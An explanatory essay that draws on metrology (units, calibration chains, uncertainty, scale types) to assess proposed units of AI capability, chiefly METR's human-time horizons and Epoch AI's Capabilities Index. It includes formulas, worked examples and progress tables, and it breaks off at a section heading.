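# What the science of measurement teaches about units for AI capability

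## How a unit of measurement becomes trustworthy

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers the definition of units, the procedures for applying those definitions, and the institutions that keep measurements comparable between countries. Most of its work concerns physical quantities such as mass, length and time. Governments and AI companies now want a similar common measure of how capable an AI system is, so that legal duties and company safeguards can take effect at a stated level.

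Suppose a rule requires developers to submit any AI system above level L to outside testing before release. The rule works only if two laboratories that examine the same system place it on the same side of L, L marks the same degree of capability next year as it does today, and the developer cannot lower the reading without making the system less capable. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when a reading falls below L by less than the test's possible error. Shops that sell food by weight have long faced these requirements, and a grocer's scale shows how metrologists meet them.

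### From the shop counter to the national standard

Before anyone checks a scale, someone has to decide exactly what it should measure. Metrologists call this quantity, together with the conditions that define it, the measurand. For a bag of frozen shrimp, the measurand is the mass of the shrimp without the bag or the ice glaze, so American inspectors thaw random packages to check that customers are not paying for water. A shop with a faultless scale can still overcharge if it includes the bag or the ice in the weight.

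*How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, explains how inspectors check a scale. A state or local inspector loads the scale up to its full capacity, 30 pounds for most grocery scales, using field standard weights, usually of one, two and five pounds plus some smaller ones. Moisture and wear slowly change the field weights, so the state periodically compares them with working standards kept in its laboratory. The laboratory checks the working standards against reference weights from NIST, and these periodically go back to NIST for comparison with the official kilogram.

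A unit is an agreed amount of a quantity, and a measurement result gives the measured thing as a multiple of that amount. American law defines the pound as an exact fraction of the kilogram, so a chain that begins with pounds of apples can end at the kilogram. Using a definition to measure something requires a procedure, called a realisation. Since 2019, the kilogram's definition has rested on a fixed value for a constant of quantum physics. NIST realises it with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. According to NIST's *Mass Revolution*, the balance measures a mass of about one kilogram to within three millionths of 1 percent, or some 30 micrograms. Its results feed into an internationally agreed value. NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards* describes how the laboratory transfers that value to a pool of platinum-iridium and stainless-steel kilograms,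 and from there to its working standards.

Each of these weights serves as a reference standard, an object, material or procedure with an agreed value that people compare others against. Calibration is the comparison that shows how an instrument's readings relate to true values. An inspector who puts a five-pound weight on the scale and reads 5.02 learns that the scale reads 0.02 pounds high at that load. Correcting the scale is a separate step. The inspector tries several loads because a scale that is accurate at one pound can be wrong at thirty.

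Together, these calibrations make the result on the shop counter traceable. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the field's shared vocabulary, defines *metrological traceability* as the connection of a result to an agreed reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the measurement uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty is a range within which the measurer believes the quantity lies, stated with a probability. Each comparison in the chain has its own error, so the uncertainty grows on the way down from the national laboratory and is largest at the checkout.

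How much uncertainty a buyer can tolerate depends on the purchase. An error of one hundredth of a pound is negligible for a bunch of bananas, but for truffles at $1,000 a pound it costs the buyer or seller $10. The JCGM definition includes a warning that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose and may still contain a mistake.

*Metrological Traceability* (Müller-Schöll, 2025) argues that traceability belongs to a measurement result, not to an instrument. The official definition, it says, encourages the common mistake of calling an instrument traceable by mentioning only calibrations. A calibration describes an instrument at one moment, after which the instrument ages, travels and gets knocked about. A relay race is therefore a better picture of traceability than a chain, because the baton changes hands at different times and may be damaged along the way. Calibrating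 a scale also involves air pressure, temperature and sometimes the local strength of gravity, each with its own units and references. Müller-Schöll works for a manufacturer of scales and has a commercial interest in careful weighing, but American practice supports the argument. To earn NIST's *Certificate of Metrological Traceability*, a state laboratory must have well-calibrated weights and staff who pass training and proficiency tests, and it must document its procedures, uncertainties and recalibration intervals.

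### Agreement within a laboratory and between laboratories

If the scale that reads 5.02 pounds does so ten times in a row, it is wrong every time, but it has excellent repeatability, which is agreement among results when the same laboratory applies the same method under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement among results from different laboratories, with different staff and equipment and sometimes different methods. It is much harder to achieve. Strangers need it because an error that one laboratory builds into all its work will show up only when another laboratory makes the same measurement.

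The kilogram shows how hard it is to make a unit trustworthy. *CIPM MRA Comparison Reports*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describe a comparison among ten participants. Six used Kibble balances, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used spheres of very pure silicon. The results of such experiments still don't agree closely enough for each laboratory to issue its own kilogram, so the participants rely on a consensus value. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts the standard uncertainty of that value at 20 micrograms, which is far smaller than everyday weighing requires. These laboratories are among the best equipped in the world and all work from the same definition, but they still check one another's results.

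### What a scale allows one to say

It is easy to infer more from a number than its scale supports. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, which means it only ranks minerals. Diamond is 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8 because diamond scratches corundum and corundum scratches topaz. Both steps are one point on the scale, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is far larger than the difference between topaz and corundum.

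Temperature in degrees Celsius lies on an interval scale, where differences can also be compared, so warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees is the same change as warming it from 15 to 20. Ratios of Celsius temperatures are still meaningless, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, a room at 20 degrees is about 3.5 percent hotter than one at 10, not twice as hot. Mass has a true zero, so it lies on a ratio scale, and four kilograms is twice as much as two.

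The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) defines quantities by the comparisons they permit. Metrologists do not assign units to ordinal quantities such as Mohs hardness. A mineral cannot have three "Mohs" of hardness in the way a bag can hold three kilograms of flour, because there is no constant amount of hardness to multiply by three. Anyone who proposes a unit of AI capability is therefore claiming that equal steps on its scale are equal amounts of something.

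A legal limit may not need that much. An ordinal scale is enough to show that a system is above a limit L, provided the order is reliable and L stays fixed. A rule needs the stronger claim if it refers to the pace of progress or to one system being twice as capable as another. Even saying that a reading is accurate to within five points requires points of roughly constant size, at least near the limit.

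### Who maintains the system

The kilogram is maintained under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty that placed a permanent bureau, the BIPM, under a committee that answers to a General Conference of member governments. The treaty excerpts in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) give each state one vote and require the conference to meet at least once every six years. BIPM counted 64 member states and 37 associates in late 2025, and has a permanent staff of only about 70. National metrology institutes, one per country, do most of the practical work. They keep the national standards and provide calibrations for everyone further down the calibration chain.

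A measurement institute earns credibility abroad by showing that its standards match those of other institutes, not by joining a treaty. Under a mutual recognition arrangement that now covers 259 institutes, each one shows this through comparisons, and the rest then accept its certificates. When Azerbaijan became a full member of the treaty in August 2026, its institute had already spent more than a decade in the arrangement, taken part in 11 international comparisons and declared 35 measurement services (BIPM, 2026).

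The system can also change in an orderly way. In October 2026 the General Conference voted to stop inserting leap seconds into Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time in most countries, from 20 May 2027. Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu à partir de 2027* (2026) explains that power grids, telecommunications and transport increasingly depend on continuous time and can malfunction when it is adjusted. Users have seven months to prepare, and they all change on the same day. Users of an AI capability scale can't prepare for a change or coordinate it if the scale's owner revises it without notice.

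Measurement practice relies on two shared guides. The International Vocabulary of Metrology defines the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement explains how to calculate and report an uncertainty. The JCGM maintains both. Seven international organisations founded the committee in 1997, as OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) recounts, and an eighth, for laboratory accreditation, joined in 2005. The guides are used far beyond physics laboratories. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 747 standards of the International Organization for Standardization refer to the uncertainty guide and 454 to the vocabulary.

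The same minutes record an unresolved disagreement over the term "measurement uncertainty". Some members wanted to redefine it in plain words as the doubt that remains about the measurand after measuring it. Of about 450 people who gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds favoured the change and half wanted more justification, which suggests that some wanted both. The committee's two working groups could not agree, and the new draft keeps the old mathematical wording. A common system can therefore work without everyone agreeing on the philosophy, as long as they all calculate and report in the same way.

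Metrologists have begun to look at AI too. At a workshop in November 2025, the committee's uncertainty group concluded that the two fields lack a shared terminology. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), proposes that such institutes serve as an independent resource for testing AI systems. NPL is making the case for its own services here, but it acknowledges that metrology's thoroughness makes it slow and that a public laboratory has less money and fewer staff than a large technology company.

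### Why a benchmark percentage is not yet a unit

The core of an AI system is the model, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The model often runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or the means to run programs, and lets it work through many steps as an agent. Testers try the system on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. A task suite with rules for marking is called a benchmark, and the system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves.

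The shrimp problem also arises in AI testing, because the same model may solve more tasks with a better scaffold, a longer time limit or five attempts instead of one. A score of 70 percent could describe the model alone, the model with one company's scaffold, or the best result anyone could get from the model. These are different measurands. A law about dangerous capability presumably concerns the best possible result, but a published score often reflects the model with one company's scaffold. Repeatability and reproducibility also differ here. A tester who runs the same model twice in the same scaffold may get slightly different scores, since most models choose their words partly at random, but a second laboratory that builds its own scaffold may get a very different score.

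The percentage of tasks solved is a sound measurement of something narrow. It counts tasks, so a system that solves 60 of 100 has solved exactly twice as many as a system that solves 30. The percentage becomes misleading when people read it as an amount of capability, because the gap between two scores depends on which tasks the suite includes. Suppose a suite has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Model A solves all the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, for a score of 60 percent, while model B solves all the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, for 70 percent. Without the easy tasks, the scores would be 20 and 40 percent. B would go from being ten points ahead to appearing twice as good, although neither model had changed.

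Even the ranking of two models can change with the mix of tasks. Suppose model A solves 90 percent of programming tasks and 50 percent of translation tasks, while model B solves 60 percent of the programming tasks and 80 percent of the translation tasks. On a suite with 50 tasks of each kind, they tie at 70 percent. With 80 programming tasks and 20 translation tasks, A wins by 82 to 64. With the mix reversed, B wins by 76 to 58. Across different suites, then, a raw percentage is not even a dependable ordinal scale of general capability.

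Benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once systems solve nearly all of a benchmark, it is saturated and its scores no longer separate them, just as a 30-pound scale can't show whether a sack weighs 50 pounds or 80. A scale maker can build a larger scale and calibrate both with the same weights, but a harder benchmark comes with a new percentage, and 40 percent on the new test has no fixed relation to 95 percent on the old one.

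A raw score resembles the height of the liquid in a thermometer without markings. The thermometer's owner can tell that today is warmer than yesterday, and a company can tell whether this month's model beats last month's by running the same suite in the same scaffold. But someone with a different thermometer can't interpret the reading. Turning it into a temperature that others can use requires an agreed scale and a calibration against it, and a law that applies to every developer needs the equivalent for AI capability. Five questions therefore apply to any proposed unit.

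1. Are the steps equal, so that a gain of ten points low on the scale represents as much capability as a gain of ten points near the top?
2. Is there a common reference, to which laboratories with different tasks and different scaffolds can relate their results?
3. Does each result come with a stated uncertainty, and does that range allow for the choice of tasks and scaffold as well as for the luck of a single run?
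4. How far can a developer with a stake in the outcome manipulate the number while the capability behind it stays the same?
5. What is the rule for decisions when the uncertainty around a reading extends to both sides of the limit, and who bears the cost of a wrong call?

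## The case for human working time as the unit

Most people have a fair idea of what a skilled worker can do in a minute, an hour or a week. METR, a non-profit research organisation, bases its measure of AI capability on that idea. It finds out how long people need for each task in a suite, then looks for the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. METR calls this length the system's time horizon and gives it in seconds, minutes or hours of human work.

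### Why working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because benchmarks saturate too quickly to show progress over many years. Human time puts the easy tests that suited OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 on the same scale as the hard ones that recent models need, since every task a person can finish takes some amount of it. Picking the shell script out of a list of four files takes about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding the bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone, takes just under an hour. Making a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster takes a working day.

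When AI systems solve nearly every task in the suite, METR can add longer tasks and time people on them. The new results are also in hours, so they can extend the old series. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an outside analysis of METR's data, describes human time as a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. It also takes the clear trend in the results as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

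Human time also anchors the scale to something outside AI. Exam designers often use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting scores have no natural unit, so an ability of 1.3 is meaningful only in comparison with other people's abilities. METR uses a similar curve but takes each task's difficulty from the time people needed. Testing another AI system therefore doesn't change the difficulty of any task or the time horizon of any earlier system.

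Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, criticise some of METR's statistics but regard this external anchor as the key idea. They cite as a precedent the Lexile scale, which American schools use to match children with books. Lexile places readers and texts on the same scale, and a reader should understand about three quarters of a text that matches their score. Similarly, a time horizon corresponds to tasks that someone can look at.

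Measuring capability in human working time makes it easier to say what a limit means. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 working hours, as a milestone, which is about how long a new employee typically takes to become useful. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. Their own tasks cover only software and research, so a one-month horizon on them would not show that an AI could do all of these things. Still, legislators can discuss whether to set a limit at a month of skilled software work much more easily than whether to set it at 150 points on an index.

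### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks. The original suite had 170: 66 single steps of software work lasting from one to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program can mark every one. METR also wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

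METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The participants worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, had about five years of experience on average, and had mostly attended highly ranked universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible.

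These people were skilled but new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors repairs to make to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates were about what the contractors' times predicted, and lower than the maintainers' times predicted. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a capable newcomer, and an experienced employee might do the same work in a few minutes.

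For each task, METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, twice the shorter time and half the longer one, while the ordinary average is 75. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its task times about 25 percent longer overall, so the choice of average affects the reported horizons.

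Dropping the failures removes almost half of people's attempts at tasks of a minute or more. METR's reason is that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. If METR instead treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, the measured lengths would rise. For tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. This was the case for 29 percent of the tasks in the later suite of 228 that Nguyen and Fithian analysed.

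The AI systems take the test only after this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try out a new model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text it processes. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

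Finally, METR fits a curve of success against task length. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve passes through 50 percent.

### The formula and a worked example

The curve has this equation:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the time people need for the task, and h is the system's 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half. With natural logarithms, the equation becomes p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which shows that, for a given β, p depends only on the ratio of t to h. For example, the predicted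 chance of success on a task twice as long as the horizon is the same whether the horizon is a minute or a day.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80 percent, the odds of success are four to one, so (h/t)^β must equal 4. Solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

METR (2026) put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.7. Then 1/β is about 1.43, (1/4)^1.43 is about 0.138, and the 80 percent horizon is 320 × 0.138, or about 44 minutes. The model would therefore have an even chance at a task of more than five hours, but would meet the modest standard of 80 percent reliability only on tasks of less than one hour. On the same curve, it would succeed at 76 percent of one-hour tasks, 43 percent of eight-hour tasks, and 20 percent of tasks of almost 39 hours.

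These numbers are close to METR's. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file after a correction in March 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 49 minutes. That corresponds to a β of about 0.77. If β were 2, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80 percent horizon of 160 minutes. Two systems with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

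Which success rate matters depends on the purpose of the rule. An employer who wants to hand over work needs a high one. A regulator who worries about misuse may care more about the task length at which a system succeeds one time in five, because an attacker can often try again. But trying again helps less than it might seem. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, never on another third, and in some runs but not others on the rest.

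METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. The formula would give one of about 27 seconds for the example above, but there is too little evidence at that end of the curve. METR estimates that it would need around 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and the tasks would have to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent of them were marked incorrectly, no system could score above 98 percent, and every system's 99 percent horizon would be zero. Even the 80 percent horizon is not fully independent of the 50 percent horizon, because both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. As a result, a model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon.

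### The record since 2019

Kwa and colleagues' strongest evidence is how regular the results are over time. The horizons range from seconds to days.

| AI system | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
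| Best public models on METR's new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model in its study had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. Steady doubling produces a straight line on this plot, and the best-fitting line had a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. They also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, which fitted much worse.

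The models then improved faster than that line. By the spring of 2026, few tasks in the suite were still hard for them, even though METR had enlarged it in January, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

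According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended work, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to judge, and the models did much worse on this work.

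At one doubling every seven months, an hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. The increase from one hour to 27 implies a doubling about every four months. That is a little slower than METR's 3.6 months, but METR fitted a trend, while the four-month figure compares single results from two different suites. At 3.6 months per doubling, 27 hours would reach METR's one-month milestone of 167 hours around September 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for that milestone was mid-2029.

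Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, show how much such figures depend on the tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this guess looked much too low, and that Cotra now expected more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better for the old kind.

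Cotra also wonders whether time horizons start to become less meaningful for projects of several weeks. Several people can often finish a month-long project sooner by writing a plan and dividing the work, which they can't usefully do when fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A school test with a hundred questions takes most of an hour, but it consists of a hundred thirty-second tasks. If year-long software projects also consist mostly of shorter tasks, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, and a one-year horizon would mean little more than a two-week one.

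Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. That would be a different measurand, and METR would have to show how it relates to a single worker's hours. The problem matters for policy because a one-month limit, the easiest milestone to explain, lies in the range where the unit's meaning is least clear.

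### What the authors disclaim

The hours in a time horizon are human working hours, and they measure how difficult a task is. METR rejects the interpretation, which people often make, that a time horizon is how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish aטask that takes a person two hours much faster. Another system could run unattended for a week without achieving anything and have a horizon of ten minutes.

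A five-hour horizon also does not mean that one can delegate every task shorter than five hours. In the worked example, the system fails one time in five on tasks that take people 44 minutes. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A more capable system may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out.

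Another restriction is that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, automatic marking and no colleagues to consult. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as limited resources and a changing environment. At a given length, the systems did worse on messier tasks. They improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the suite, which is some reassurance about the trend, but even the messier half was much less messy than ordinary office work.

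METR trusts the trend more than any single model's figure. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the main authors could not say whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but still stood by the long-run doubling time. Both positions can be reasonable. If METR's tasks happened to suit AI systems, so that every reported horizon was twice as long as it should be, the ratio between any two models would still be correct, and so would the doubling time. Models would reach one month of work one doubling time later, a delay of less than four months at the latest pace.

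*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, found the same pattern after repeating METR's calculations under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption, while just accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The slope is robust to an error that affects all tasks equally, but not to one that grows with task length. For example, if stronger programmers took on the harder tasks, METR's times for long tasks would be too short compared with its times for short ones, and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The risk of such an error is greatest for the newest models, because their horizons depend on long tasks, for which METR more often estimated the time than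 measured it.

A forecaster mainly needs a reliable trend, but a regulator who sets a limit of 40 hours has to apply it to one model at a time. If that model's figure could be wrong by a factor of two, a reading of 27 hours does not show that the model is below the limit, however well METR knows the slope of the trend.

### Horsepower and its horse

James Watt also chose a familiar worker as his unit. In the 1780s he wanted to sell steam engines to mill owners who used horses, and they wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. By the usual account, Watt estimated that a mill horse walked round a circle 12 feet in radius 144 times an hour, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. That is about 32,600 foot-pounds of work a minute (a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot). Watt rounded it up to 33,000, a rate few real horses could keep up all day.

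The exaggeration did no lasting harm. Once engineers had agreed that one horsepower was 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, they could rate an engine without a horse, by timing how long the engine took to lift a known weight a known distance. One horsepower is about 746 watts, and the watt is defined through the kilogram, the metre and the second, so anyone can trace an engine's rating to the same standards used for everyday measurements.

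The change was possible because the horse had only set the size of the unit. Power is force times distance divided by time, and people could already measure all three. Power is also the same quantity whether a horse, a water wheel or an engine supplies it. Two equal engines on one shaft can supply twice the power of one, whereas two AI systems with one-hour horizons do not make a system with a two-hour horizon.

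METR's unit depends on people much more than Watt's depended on horses. A stopwatch measures an hour more accurately than METR needs, but the length of each task has to come from people. Whenever METR adds a task, it must find someone to do it or estimate how long they would take. METR could fix the times for a published set of tasks by agreement, much as Watt fixed the strength of a horse. An "hour" would then keep its meaning on those tasks even if programmers became faster, and laboratories would have a common standard for comparison. They still couldn't work out the length of a new task from that agreement. For that they would need a way to calculate difficulty from the task itself, as an engineer calculates the work in raising a load from its weight and the height of the lift.

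## The case for a statistical index over many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, measures capability without timing people. It estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the AI models that have taken it, and a model's ability from the benchmarks on which it does well. The index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes the code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded that work and two of its researchers took part, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

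### Why combine benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one covers the whole history of modern AI. The earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Results from models and benchmarks between these extremes connect the two ends of the scale. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and continue the same series.

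The index is also easy to produce. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other scores from developers and public leaderboards, and the calculation takes a few seconds. The benchmarks cover a broad range of tasks, including mathematics, story writing, questions about videos and software work.

Human time can also be a poor guide to what is hard for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian applied item response theory to METR's results and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. An index that estimates difficulty directly from AI results avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on human time.

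### How the calculation works

Epoch's method sounds circular, since capable models are those that do well on hard benchmarks, and hard benchmarks are those on which capable models do badly. But one can solve for both at once, as with simultaneous equations. The formula in the 2025 paper uses the same logistic function σ as METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly as ability increases.

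Suppose models P and Q have taken an easy test and a hard test, while model R has taken only the easy one. Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | 82% | not taken | 1.5 |

P's ability is 1 because σ(1) is 0.73. The same calculation with the other easy-test scores gives abilities of 2 for Q and 1.5 for R. Q scores 50 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must equal Q's ability of 2. P's ability is one unit below that difficulty, and P scores 12 percent. Since σ(−2) is 0.12, the hard test's slope must be 2. R's expected score on the hard test is therefore σ(2 × (1.5 − 2)), or σ(−1), which is 27 percent.

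Suppose a fourth model, S, appears when the easy test is so close to saturation that nobody runs it. S scores 88 percent on the hard test, which gives it an ability of 3. S and R have no test in common, but the calculation still places S 1.5 units above R.

This is possible because P and Q were run on both tests. Without them, low scores on the hard test could mean either that the test was hard or that the models run on it were weak. Exam boards have the same problem when they compare candidates who sat different papers, and they often solve it by putting some of the same questions in both. ECI instead links benchmarks through models that were run on more than one of them, so Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

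The example has five scores for P, Q and R and five unknown numbers, so there is exactly one solution. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores and 253 unknown numbers, and no solution could match every score. They chose the values that minimized the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The result accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in the scores. Exam designers usually apply such formulas to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

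### What a point means

The scores determine neither the scale's zero point nor the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty in the example leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also gives the same predictions.

Whoever runs the calculation therefore has to choose a zero and a step size. The 2025 paper gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores fix the zero and the step size, as the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water do on a Celsius thermometer.

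One point is a twentieth of the gap between the two anchor models. On a given benchmark, a one-point gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but the factor differs between benchmarks. In the worked example, one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on the easy test and 7.4 on the hard one. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though whether equal steps are equal amounts of capability is a separate question.

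The index's zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a model at 174 is not 16 percent more capable than GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 also doesn't show which jobs a model could do. Epoch partly makes up for this by publishing the score to expect on each benchmark at each value of the index. A specialised model can have a low general score and still be excellent in its own field, so Epoch also calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

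### The record so far

Epoch AI's data from September 2026 supply the first six values below. The last two are from November.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | 169 |
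| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2's 174 was above the trend. The September trend line, extended to the week of the model's release, gives about 168, and the new record was at the top of the 90 percent range of 164 to 174.

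METR's time horizons offer a check on the index. When Epoch launched ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues also found that their ability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

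This agreement is good evidence that the two measures track something in common, because one bases difficulty on people and the other on AI results. It is weaker evidence about capability in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR has also taken up the idea of an index, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on modelling one called MCI.

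### What keeps the scale in place

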